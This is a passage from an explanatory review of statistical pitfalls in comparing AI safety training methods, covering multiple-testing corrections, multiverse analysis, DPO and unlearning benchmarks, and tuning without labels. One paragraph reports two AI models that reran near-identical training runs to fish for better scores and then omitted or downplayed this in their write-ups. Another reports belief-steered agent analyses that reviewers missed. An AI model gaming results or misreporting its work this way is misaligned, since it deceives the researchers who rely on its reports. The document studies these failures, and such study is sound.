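A team that knows how many tests it ran can correct for them. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives $0.05/20 = 0.0025$. The chance of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5% however the tests are correlated. The stricter threshold also makes real gains harder to detect. In the earlier example, detecting a three-point gain took 44 seeds per method. With the correction, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.02 and the team needs about 83.

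Holm's method gives the same guarantee with less loss of statistical power. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/20$, the next with $0.05/19$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It is better suited to a study that screens many benchmarks for side effects than to a paper that makes one central claim.

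Bonferroni and Holm are stricter than necessary when tests are strongly correlated. A permutation test takes the correlation into account. The team shuffles the method labels across training runs, keeping each run's scores together, and records the largest standardised gap on any of the 20 measures. Repeating this shows how large the largest gap tends to be by chance. With five runs per method, there are only 126 possible splits, so the p-value cannot fall below about 0.008.

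All these corrections require a list of the tests, or at least their number, and with forking paths researchers have neither. In *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, Rubin (2017) considers a stricter significance threshold, preregistration, sensitivity analyses and abandoning this style of testing. Gelman and Loken recommend analysing all the relevant comparisons when new data are hard to get, rather than focusing on the significant ones.

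### Running every defensible analysis

Multiverse analysis puts that advice into practice. The researchers list the defensible options for each choice, run every combination, and show all the results. A team with three models, four benchmarks, two judges, two prompts, three checkpoints and two metrics has 288 combinations, but most of them take little extra compute. For each seed, the team trains each method once on each of the three models and generates 72 sets of replies, then scores those same replies with both judges and both metrics.

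Plotting the 288 gaps in order of size gives a specification curve. If the new method leads in 280 of them, the choice of analysis doesn't explain its lead. If it leads in only 30 and all of those use the same judge, the lead may come from that judge rather than from the method. The 288 gaps all come from the same few training runs, so they are not independent evidence. To test the whole curve, the team can shuffle the method labels as before and count how often the shuffled data give a median gap at least as large as the real one.

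Researchers' decisions about which analyses are defensible can also depend on the results. A team could add dozens of insensitive tests to hide a harmful side effect, or leave out the benchmark on which its method fails. Del Giudice and Gangestad have warned that a multiverse analysis can become an analytic "black hole" if researchers don't justify the alternatives they include. A judge that misses most harmful replies should count less than one that agrees with human raters.

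### AI agents as analysts

Human analysts rarely record the analyses they decide not to report, so researchers used to have little direct evidence about them. AI agents can log every analysis they run. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) used this to study how a prior belief affects an analysis. The study gave agents real datasets on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent's instructions included a short paragraph stating a belief on one side of the question and asked for a rigorous analysis, without requesting a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds, then chose one to report.

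On all four questions, agents with opposing beliefs reported different results from the same data. For immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as that between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to attitudes, which shows that analysis choices alone can produce a gap.

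In the logs, the two sides had nearly identical results in the first round. In one case, an anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent both found a negative effect in a simple regression. The first treated it as evidence, while the second attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. The two sides' results moved further apart over the ten rounds, and the final choice of what to report widened the gap again.

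Reviewers could not reliably identify the steering from the final reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 analyses, and a majority of three human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. The reviewers saw about as much detail as a published paper gives, and the human experts often disagreed with one another, so a pass doesn't show that an analysis was the best one available.

To measure how unusual a reported result is, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value. If $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the defensible ones, the m-value of a reported result $t_0$ is

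$$m = 2\min\{\Pr(T \le t_0),\ \Pr(T \ge t_0)\}.$$

An m-value is based on different analyses of the same data, unlike a p-value, which is based on hypothetical new data analyzed in the same way. In the invented safety study, suppose a paper reports a six-point gain and only 10 of the 288 combinations give a gain at least that large. If all combinations count equally, $m = 2 \times 10/288 \approx 0.07$.

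For the immigration question, agents generated 4,392 analyses that passed review, at a cost of about $100. Of the results human teams had reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn analyses at random from the same collection. Of the statistically significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05.

Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, but the m-value cannot distinguish selection from better judgement. A human analyst who avoids a mistake that most agents make will also get an unusual result. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that were absent from the agents' analyses. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), a study of 150 agents working on stock-market data, likewise found that the agents never proposed some of the choices human researchers make.

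In that study, a single choice explained up to 95% of the variation between agents. Written reviews from other AI systems barely reduced this variation. Showing the agents the highest-rated papers nearly eliminated it, because the agents imitated them. Close agreement between AI analysts can therefore come from copying.

Agents sometimes reach similar conclusions. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), language models reanalyzing the data reached the original paper's conclusion in 95% of studies, compared with 83% for humans. The models' estimates of effect size matched the originals less well, with a correlation of 0.46.

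A list of choices written in advance can miss some that analysts make. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) built a system that extracts the choices from finished code instead. They applied it to 204 AI analyses from *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) and 19 human ones, all of which tested whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. In the original human study, 29 teams had reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, so their estimates for darker-skinned players ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card to almost three times the odds.

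Balaji and colleagues found 17 choices that came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and on which the analyses were substantially split. Of these, the method of estimating standard errors mattered most to the verdict on whether the effect was supported. Together, the 17 choices predicted only about 26% of the variation in verdicts among held-out analyses, so a multiverse analysis that varied only the main choices could still understate the disagreement.

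The written reports were also incomplete. From the prose alone, the system recovered about 64% of the choices in the AI analyses and 53% in the human ones. Some of the rest may have been described too vaguely to identify, but 7–9% of choices appeared only in the code.

These agents mostly chose among defensible analyses, but two models in an experiment by the research group Epoch AI went further and fished for good scores. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method better than a strong baseline. When they made little progress, both repeated almost identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and for some metrics, and Sol left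 its reruns out of its write-up.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain of a recent human-designed method. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times and excluded out-of-scope improvements. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. The experiment covered one task and two models, so it can't show how often agents do this. The evaluators found the reruns because they could read the transcripts, which readers of an ordinary paper don't have.

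### Why years of test-set reuse did less harm than expected

Machine-learning researchers have for years used the same public test sets to choose between models, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on them as common practice. If these practices have fitted models to those test questions, scores should fall on new questions, and the newest models should lose the most because their developers had the longest to adapt to the test sets.

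In 2019, Recht and colleagues checked whether repeated use of the same test sets had distorted comparisons between models. They built new test sets for two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that scores generally fell, but models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, with little or no sign of distortion from repeated use.

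Roelofs and colleagues examined about a hundred contests on Kaggle, a site where many teams work on the same prediction task. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data, which determine the public ranking, while the organisers hold back another part for the private ranking. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that the public ranking was a very good guide to the private one, a result its authors found surprising.

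A hyperparameter search overtunes if it settles on a configuration that does better in validation but worse on new data than one it had already found. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found some overtuning in about 40% of the searches it examined.

These results show that a test set can remain useful after repeated use, but several of the conditions that helped are weaker in safety research. The first is test set size. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that machine-learning test sets typically have at least ten thousand items, and ImageNet's has 50,000. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), the worst-case inflation after testing $i$ models on $N$ items grows like $\sqrt{i/N}$. For the same number of models, the worst-case inflation is therefore about 22 times as large on a benchmark of 100 harmful requests as on ImageNet. This bound assumes an analyst who exploits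 every score, so ordinary reuse should inflate results much less.

Image benchmarks also have many labels, which makes a test set harder to overfit, as *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues. A safety judge often has only two labels, harmful and harmless.

Two methods applied to the same starting model will often fail on the same requests, which reduces the noise in the measured gap between them. If two equally safe models get different verdicts on only 10 of 100 requests, the standard error of the gap is about 3.2 points. If each fails on 20% of requests and their failures are unrelated, the standard error is about 5.7 points. Even 3.2 points is too large to support a claimed gain of two or three points.

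Researchers could test a safety benchmark by writing new requests with the original procedure and rescoring published models, as Recht and colleagues did with images. A stable ranking would show that reusing the requests had done little harm. The test would not detect results inflated by the choice of judge, prompt or metric. ImageNet researchers had little freedom to make choices like these, because the labels and the way of counting errors were already fixed.

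## Safety training methods compared again under controlled tuning

Researchers can avoid several of these problems by retraining the competing methods in one program and under common rules. They still have to decide whether to give every method the same settings, give each the same number of trials, or tune each until it is close to its best. Several groups have now re-run preference optimisation, unlearning and other safety-relevant methods in these ways, and the rules they chose affected which method performed best.

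### Twenty variants of DPO

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with plain DPO and 19 variants, using five random seeds for each method. All 100 runs used the same program, and each variant differed from plain DPO only in its loss function, the formula that training minimises. The training pairs were the model's own answers to school mathematics problems, and the test used 1,319 other problems of the same kind.

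Plain DPO averaged 49.8%. Eleven variants averaged higher and eight lower, but after correction for 19 tests, none of the eleven was significantly better. Only SimPO differed significantly, scoring 11.5 points below plain DPO. The paper concludes that the choice of loss function changes the score by about 1 point and that developers can safely use plain DPO.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The best variant, ORPO, averaged 53.9%, a gain of 4.1 points, but its p-value of 0.013 missed the corrected significance threshold of 0.0026. A confidence interval with the same correction runs from about −2 to 10 points, so the data are compatible with no gain or a large one. If both methods vary between runs as much as plain DPO did (a standard deviation of 2.3 points), five seeds per method give about a one-in-five chance of detecting a true gain of 4 points at the corrected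 threshold. For an 80% chance, the true gain would have to be nearly 8 points. The paper states that its design could reliably detect gains of 1 point, which is not possible with that much variation.

### Seeds that changed nothing

The study also had a data-loading bug. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the training examples, has its own seed that defaults to 0, and the study's code never passed it the seed chosen for the run. Every run of a method therefore saw the same examples in the same order. Training also began from the same existing weights, so nothing random remained. In the study's core comparison of methods, DPO scored exactly 51.18% under three different seeds. Taken at face value, those scores would imply that DPO has no run-to-run variation.

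After the fault was found, the study retrained five methods with a corrected program, using three seeds for each. DPO scored 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%, all below the original figure, so the default order of the data had happened to raise its score. SimPO fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. The ranking of the five methods stayed the same.

The corrected runs give better evidence for IPO than the 100-run comparison did. IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, averaged 52.2%, 3.2 points more than DPO, and its worst run beat DPO's best by 2.4 points. Three seeds per method can't settle whether IPO is better, especially with several methods being compared, but a consistent gain of that size is hard to reconcile with an estimate that the choice of loss function changes the score by about 1 point.

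The fault's effect on the 100 runs is unclear. The 12 variants whose final loss never changed between seeds probably had identical runs. The test always took the model's most likely next word, so identical models should have received identical scores. Yet the reported accuracies of all 20 variants differ between seeds, with standard deviations from 0.6 to 5.1 points. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The variation used in its significance tests may therefore not come from differences between training runs.

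### One setting for different formulas

The study gave every method a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. It also set a quantity called $\beta$ to 0.1 for DPO, IPO, KTO (another variant) and SimPO. In DPO, $\beta$ multiplies a log-probability summed over the whole answer, and it controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. SimPO uses no starting model for comparison and averages over the words of the answer instead:

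$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

Here $y_w$ is the better answer to prompt $x$, $y_l$ is the worse one, $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the better answer's score should exceed the worse one's. The study set $\gamma$ to 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the better answer reaches that margin only if its average log-probability per token is higher by $0.5/0.1 = 5$, which means its typical token would have to be about 150 times as probable as a typical token of the worse answer. With $\beta = 2$, a factor of about 1.3 would be enough.

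Researchers normally give SimPO a much larger $\beta$ than DPO for this reason. Its inventors used values of 2 and above. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tried 3.5 and 4.5 for SimNPO, an unlearning method that averages over tokens in the same way. According to the DPO study, each variant was run at its published defaults, but the study's own list of settings contradicts this for SimPO. The only significant result among the 19 comparisons may therefore reflect an unsuitable setting. However, a low $\beta$ did not always hurt SimPO, which had the highest score of all with the same value on a model of 7 billion parameters.

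### Rankings that change with model size

That reversal is the study's other main result. The table gives accuracy for five methods, including supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate correct answers. The scores for the smaller model come from the corrected runs. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the required format, while flexible scoring accepts the number anywhere in the reply.

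| Method | 1.5 billion, strict | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

With the larger models, SimPO moves from last to first under strict scoring, and supervised fine-tuning moves from first to last. Under flexible scoring, DPO leads the larger models and SimPO comes fourth, so much of SimPO's advantage at that size came from writing answers in the expected format. The random seeds also did not work for the larger models, so each of their scores amounts to one run, and SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO under strict scoring could be sampling error on 1,319 questions. The finding that DPO overtakes supervised fine-tuning is better supported, since it appears under both ways of scoring.

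At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five methods differed by 19.3 points on the kind of problem used in training, but by 0.54 points on harder competition mathematics. On general reasoning tests, the trained models differed by 0.47 points. The study did not measure refusals or harmful answers, so a safety team would have to run its own experiment to learn whether the same methods also differ greatly on requests like those in its training data and hardly at all on unfamiliar ones.

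### How much DPO depends on its own settings

Using a shared setting would do little damage if DPO worked about equally well across a sensible range of settings. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* by training models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, across a grid of learning rates and values of $\beta$. They scored the trained models on eleven benchmarks, four of which use an AI judge to rate conversation.

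At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst configurations were about 295 Elo points apart. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a lead of $\Delta$ points corresponds to a win probability of $1/(1+10^{-\Delta/400})$, so the best configuration would beat the worst in about 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's whole improvement over the model it started from was 176 points, or a win probability of 73%, and the worst configurations left the model worse than before. A careless choice of learning rate and $\beta$ can therefore lower the rating by more than DPO's whole improvement, which would make DPO a very weak baseline.

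Borrowing settings from an earlier paper doesn't reliably prevent this. Mahadik and colleagues ranked the same nine configurations at each model size. The rankings agreed fairly well between the two smallest models and among the three largest, but settings that did well on a small model tended to do badly on a large one, with correlations ranging from −0.13 to −0.72. Changing the preference data had an even stronger effect. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best configuration on one dataset was the worst of the nine on another.

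These results suggest another explanation for the reversal between SimPO and supervised fine-tuning. If the best settings change with model size, and change differently for each method, fixed settings will favour different methods at different sizes. The study by Mahadik and colleagues makes this explanation plausible but does not confirm it, because it tested only DPO, used a newer family of models and measured conversation as well as fixed skills. It also trained each configuration with a single seed, so luck probably accounts for some of the extreme gaps. The judge's quirks are unlikely to explain them, because two AI judges agreed on models above 0.6 billion parameters.

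Choosing the configuration with the lowest validation loss, the usual shortcut, also failed. Validation loss measures how well the model fits preference pairs held out of training. Configurations chosen this way scored, on average, about halfway between the best and the worst on the benchmarks. Stopping early and comparing configurations at that point worked better. After about 30% of training, their ranking correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. For the 4-billion-parameter model, picking the leader at that point gave the best final configuration, while copying the winner from the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave the worst.

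Some papers that propose new methods do tune their baselines. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) proposed training a model once with DPO or SimPO, then starting again from the original model with the trained one as the reference model. For every method, they first searched for the best $\beta$ or $\gamma$ at a fixed learning rate, then for the best learning rate. Pre-DPO gained about 2.5 points on two conversation benchmarks, and the search makes it unlikely that an untuned baseline explains the gain. However, searching one setting at a time can miss a good combination, which is why Mahadik and colleagues recommend searching the learning rate and $\beta$ together. Pre-DPO may also have had more tuning in total than plain DPO, because it trains twice and can use a tuned model from the first round before running its own search in the second.

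### Unlearning methods that swapped places

Unlearning makes the choice of settings harder because a method has to forget and retain at once. Methods differ in which learning rates achieve both, yet benchmarks often ignore this. Of eight earlier benchmarks for models that handle both images and text, five used one set of hyperparameters for all methods, according to Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*

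Chew and colleagues tested nine methods for removing a model's knowledge of real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. They scored each method by the model's average performance on knowledge it should keep minus its average performance on knowledge it should lose, using images and questions that were not in the training data. The methods included RMU, which pushes the model's internal representations of the unwanted material towards a random vector, and KL Min, which trains against the unwanted answers while keeping other outputs close to the original model's.

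On the model LLaVA-1.5-7B with a shared learning rate of $10^{-5}$, RMU clearly outperformed KL Min, which seemed to have no effect. At $5\times10^{-5}$, KL Min outperformed RMU by a wide margin. Two papers could therefore have treated both methods identically, one at each learning rate, and published opposite conclusions.

The team then searched for good settings for each method separately, choosing them by results on the training data. For LLaVA, the search gave $5\times10^{-5}$ for both RMU and KL Min, so one of the two shared settings had happened to suit both, though nobody could have known which one without searching. KL Min ranked third of the nine methods and RMU fifth.

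The best method overall was one of the oldest and simplest. GADiff (gradient difference) adds two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\ell] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\ell].$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss, which is high when the model gives an answer low probability. The formula rewards the model for getting worse at the material to forget and better at the material to keep, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ set the balance. GADiff ranked first on LLaVA and second on a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, behind SCRUB, another older method. MANU, a more recent method that had beaten GADiff on an earlier benchmark, ranked sixth on LLaVA and fifth on Qwen3-VL-8B.

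GADiff's lead is too large to dismiss as noise, even though the team used only one seed. In the published scores, it was about 26 points ahead of the next method on LLaVA and about 22 points ahead of the third-place method on Qwen3-VL. But it also damaged knowledge the model should have kept. On LLaVA, accuracy in classifying images that the model should still recognise fell from 72% to 48%. The score weights forgetting and retention equally, so a developer who cares more about retention might prefer SCRUB.

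The lower ranks are less secure because the search was small. It covered four learning rates for each of the eight methods that have one, and 12 of the 16 chosen rates lie at an edge of their range, 11 of them at the top. On Qwen3-VL, the team tried KL Min only up to $2\times10^{-5}$, less than half the rate that had worked on LLaVA. The method made the model forget almost nothing and came seventh, which may reflect the range more than the method. With IDK, which trains the model to reply that it doesn't know, three of the four learning rates left the model's knowledge of fruits nearly intact on one test. Only the highest rate worked, so IDK would also have looked useless on that test if the range had stopped one step lower.

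In *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), finding a good configuration took up to seven rounds of tuning, and a new model or dataset required up to six more. The training loss was little help because it changed steadily while the results on test questions first improved and then got worse. A team that stops tuning a baseline after two or three rounds may underestimate it without realizing it.

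### When the definition of success decides the winner

Even a careful search needs a rule for choosing the best configuration. Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about fictitious authors and must then forget some of them. They planned 27 trials for each method, and the listed search ranges contain 20 to 27 configurations, so the tuning budgets were nearly equal.

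They scored each method on three things. Forgetting measures how little of the target text the model can still produce. Privacy measures how closely the model resembles one that never saw the target text, when an attacker tries to work out whether that text was in its training data. Utility covers other knowledge and fluent writing. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$H = \frac{3}{1/F + 1/P + 1/U}.$$

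A single very low component makes the harmonic mean low, however high the others are. The table compares the final scores of four of the eight methods with their scores when privacy is left out. GradDiff is another name for GADiff, and AltPO trains the model to give plausible false answers instead of the real facts.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Score with privacy | Score without privacy |
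|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

SimNPO ranked first of the eight methods and GradDiff last when the score included privacy. When the same models were scored without privacy, GradDiff ranked first and SimNPO sixth.

There is a good argument for keeping privacy in the overall score. A model trained without the target text scores only 0.31 on forgetting, because it can still guess some of the wording. GradDiff's 0.97 is therefore a sign that it has damaged the model's behaviour around the topic, which an attacker can detect. If privacy is left out, the model that never saw the text scores about 0.47 overall, and six of the eight methods rank above it, even though it is supposed to be the ideal. A developer who only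 wants to remove dangerous knowledge may still be happy with a model that has forgotten too much.

The tuning used the selection rule that left out privacy, because measuring privacy required a retrained model, which a developer would not normally have. The search therefore favoured GradDiff configurations that forgot aggressively, and the final ranking then penalised them for it. A gentler configuration from the same trials might have finished higher. Dorna and colleagues warn that the rule for choosing configurations can change rankings significantly, although they give figures only for changes in the final score. GradDiff's last place therefore reflects both the method and the rule used to choose its settings.

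Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, compared seven methods on eight benchmarks, including hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. They plotted forgetting against utility for every setting they tried, rather than choosing a single configuration, and kept the settings that no other setting of the same method beat on both. These points form the method's frontier. The area under the frontier summarises the trade-offs available to a user, and it equals 1 if a method forgets as much as required without losing any utility. The comparison used about 2,400 settings, or roughly 43 for each method on each benchmark, and took about 2,000 hours on H100 processors.

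PINT had an average area of 0.95, and no other method exceeded 0.90. It was the best or within 1% of the best on six of the eight benchmarks. All methods had the same data, optimiser and training budget, so this is much stronger support for PINT than a single table of scores would be. However, PINT's inventors ran the comparison and designed one of the benchmarks. Comparing frontiers also doesn't remove selection bias, because luck pushes the frontier further outwards for a method with noisier scores or more settings tried.

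### Safeguards that should survive further training

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and some safety methods are designed to keep working after that. Comparing these methods therefore involves a second set of hyperparameters, those of the later training. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi and colleagues found that conclusions about durability depended on details of the evaluation, so a safeguard could look durable when tested one way and fail when tested another.

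Rankings of safeguards may be more stable than the judgment of any single safeguard. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) tested eleven methods for stopping the image generator Stable Diffusion from producing violent, sexual or otherwise harmful pictures. They trained each protected model further on harmless captioned photographs and measured whether harmful pictures came back. The training had three levels: light, which used LoRA for one to three passes through the data; moderate, which changed only the layers linking text to image; and full, which changed every weight over 10 to 20 passes.

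RECE ranked first under full and moderate training and second under light training, while FMN and AdvUnlearn took the last two places every time. The order of the other methods was less stable. UCE, the method on which RECE builds, fell from second under full training to seventh under light training, while Scissorhands rose from eighth to third. Across all eleven methods, the ranking under full training has a rank correlation of 0.86 with the ranking under moderate training and 0.61 with the ranking under light training. The ranks are a better guide than the scores, because the published formula gives 0.5 when harmfulness doesn't change and so can't produce the perfect score reported for SalUn, which had almost no harmful output to lose.

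The choice of test prompts affected some methods more than others. After full training, UCE's robustness score was 0.94 on one set of harmful prompts and 0.38 on a set designed to defeat safeguards. A method called ESD scored 0.68 and 0.02 on the same two sets. RECE scored highest on both, but by only 0.001 on the harder set. When Alam and colleagues used captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi for the further training, a method called MACE had the best average.

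The highest- and lowest-ranked methods mostly kept their places, which is evidence against the strongest concern, that a change of settings can make any safeguard rank first. The results are less useful for choosing between two safeguards in the middle of the table. They also come from image generators, so rankings may not be as stable for language models.

### An early example from safe reinforcement learning

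Controlled comparisons of safety methods began before these studies. In constrained reinforcement learning, a system must maximize reward while keeping a separate cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit $d$. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI released Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks with such limits, and used it to compare several algorithms in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

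One of these, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), builds the limit into each update in much the same way that TRPO limits how far the model moves. The alternative was to take ordinary PPO or TRPO and subtract a penalty, $\lambda$ times the cost, from the reward. The program raises $\lambda$ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big),$$

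where $J_C$ is the average cost and $\eta$ sets how fast the penalty adapts. This much simpler approach kept to the limits more reliably than CPO did.

Neglect of a competitor's method probably doesn't explain CPO's weaker result, because Achiam had been the lead author of the paper that introduced CPO. The comparison still has the same limitations as other work of its time. The penalty method has extra hyperparameters, including $\eta$ and the starting value of $\lambda$, and a poor choice can make the cost swing above and below the limit. CPO depends on approximations that can be implemented in more than one way. A general claim that penalties beat built-in limits would need searches over both sets of choices, and the result for small simulated robots is weak evidence about training language models.

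### Same settings, same budget, or each at its best

To make their comparisons fair, these studies held different things equal. In the earlier notation for a new method $N$ and a baseline $B$, a comparison with the same settings estimates $\mu(N,c)-\mu(B,c)$ for a chosen configuration $c$. A comparison with the same budget estimates the difference between the results the two methods reach, on average, after $n$ trials each. A comparison of each method at its best is meant to estimate $N^*-B^*$.

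These quantities can differ in sign even without noise. In the following invented example, each of two methods is run at three learning rates.

| Learning rate | New method | Baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 72 | −22 |
| Medium | 70 | 74 | −4 |
| High | 78 | 60 | +18 |

When both methods use the same settings, the baseline scores 22 or 4 points higher than the new method, or 18 points lower, depending on the learning rate. If each method gets one trial at a randomly chosen learning rate, the baseline averages 68.7 and the new method 66. When each uses its best learning rate, the new method scores 78 and the baseline 74.

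The 20 DPO variants ran under nearly the same settings. This design takes few resources and keeps a researcher from favouring one method through extra tuning. The results are useful in practice when a developer has to use those settings, for instance because an existing training system fixes them. Otherwise, the results depend on an unjustified choice of settings, and the shared value of $\beta$ meant something different in SimPO's formula than in the others.

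Dorna and colleagues gave the methods nearly equal numbers of tuning trials. Their result is useful to a developer who can run about 25 trials, but a comparison with equal numbers of trials can still be unfair. GradDiff had two settings, so 20 trials covered five learning rates and four values of the other setting. NPO, another method in the comparison, had three settings, and 27 trials covered only three values of each. The same number of trials tests fewer values of each setting when a method has more settings, which is fair only if ease of tuning counts as part of a method's merit.

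Chew and colleagues wanted to compare each method at its best. Because many of the learning rates they chose were at the edge of the range, they measured something closer to each method's best under a small tuning budget. Shkabrii and colleagues came closer to the original goal with their larger search. But no experiment can observe $N^*$ directly, because a wider search might always find something better. Researchers can only widen the range until scores drop at its edges, as Cooper and colleagues recommend.

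Comparing methods at their best settings also takes the most compute. Mahadik and colleagues used 11,849 hours on H100 processors to map two settings of a single method, with one seed per configuration and no model above 14 billion parameters. Few teams could do the same for several methods on a much larger model, and the best settings for small models may not carry over. Where a full search is feasible, it is useful to run both methods over one wide grid, because researchers can then calculate all three gaps from the same runs. The grid has to contain the good range of each method, and the winning configurations still need fresh runs.

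## Tuning with answers that will be missing in deployment

The teams that retuned these safety methods could all measure which configuration worked best. They had mathematics problems with known solutions, facts that the model was supposed to forget, or harmful prompts and a judge to rate the output. A developer who wants to train a model to stop deceiving people may have nothing comparable, because people can't label deception they don't notice. Hidden tuning effort may therefore do more damage in safety research than elsewhere in machine learning.

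### The argument and what it would cost a developer

The argument has four steps:

1. A method's reported score depends on its configuration.
2. The researchers chose that configuration using labels for the property they cared about, such as which answers were deceptive.
3. For some failures that matter, a developer will not have those labels. Examples are deception that the model conceals and work too difficult for people to judge.
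4. The developer will have to choose a configuration in some other way and will usually get a worse one, so the reported score overstates what the method will deliver.

A fresh test of the winning configuration doesn't solve this problem, because the developer might not have found a configuration that good without the labels.

How much the developer loses depends on how well a substitute score, such as the verdict of people who miss some of the deception, tracks the true one. Suppose that the true scores of a method's configurations are normally distributed with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and that the substitute score has correlation $r$ with them. With true labels, the best of $n$ configurations averages $\mu + c_n\tau$, where $c_n$ is the best-of-$n$ constant, 1.87 for 20 tries. A developer who picks the configuration with the best substitute score gets, on average,

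$$\mu + r\,c_n\,\tau.$$

The developer therefore keeps only a fraction $r$ of the benefit of tuning. Methods that are more sensitive to their settings lose more, which can change the ranking, as in this invented example.

| | New method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average configuration | 70 | 73 |
| Standard deviation between configurations | 4 | 1 |
| Best of 20, chosen with true labels | 77.5 | 74.9 |
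| Best of 20, chosen with a substitute ($r = 0.3$) | 72.2 | 73.6 |

Both methods had 20 trials, so the comparison was fair by the usual standard. But the new method still does worse for any developer whose substitute has a correlation below about 0.53.

### Oracle selection

Researchers met this problem earlier in domain generalisation, which aims to train models that work on kinds of data they have never seen. A classifier might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then be tested on sketches. Labelled sketches are unavailable by definition, so the researcher must choose hyperparameters without them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) found that some researchers had not reported how they made this choice, so they may have used the test data.

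Oracle selection means choosing a configuration by its score on labelled data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared it with two rules that a developer could follow without those labels. One uses validation data from the training domains. The other leaves out each training domain in turn, trains on the rest, and picks the configuration that does best on the omitted domains.

They put nine algorithms and seven image datasets into one program. They tried 20 random configurations of each algorithm for every test domain and repeated the study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. The baseline was plain training, which pools the training domains and minimises the average error. Under all three selection rules, no algorithm beat the baseline by more than one point on average.

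The tuned baseline also beat the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found on four datasets. On the dataset that includes photographs and sketches, for example, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. This comparison is less even, because the baseline used a larger network and more varied training images than most earlier work. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that the competing methods might also improve with these advantages. The comparison under equal conditions is better evidence that much of the claimed progress had not come from the new algorithms.

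The selection rule mattered most on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. Colour helps to predict the label, but the relationship between the two changes between domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to find features that predict the label in the same way in every domain, so it should learn to ignore colour. The table gives average accuracy on the unseen domains.

| How the configuration was chosen | IRM | Plain training |
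|---|---|---|
| Validation data from the training domains | 51.8 | 52.0 |
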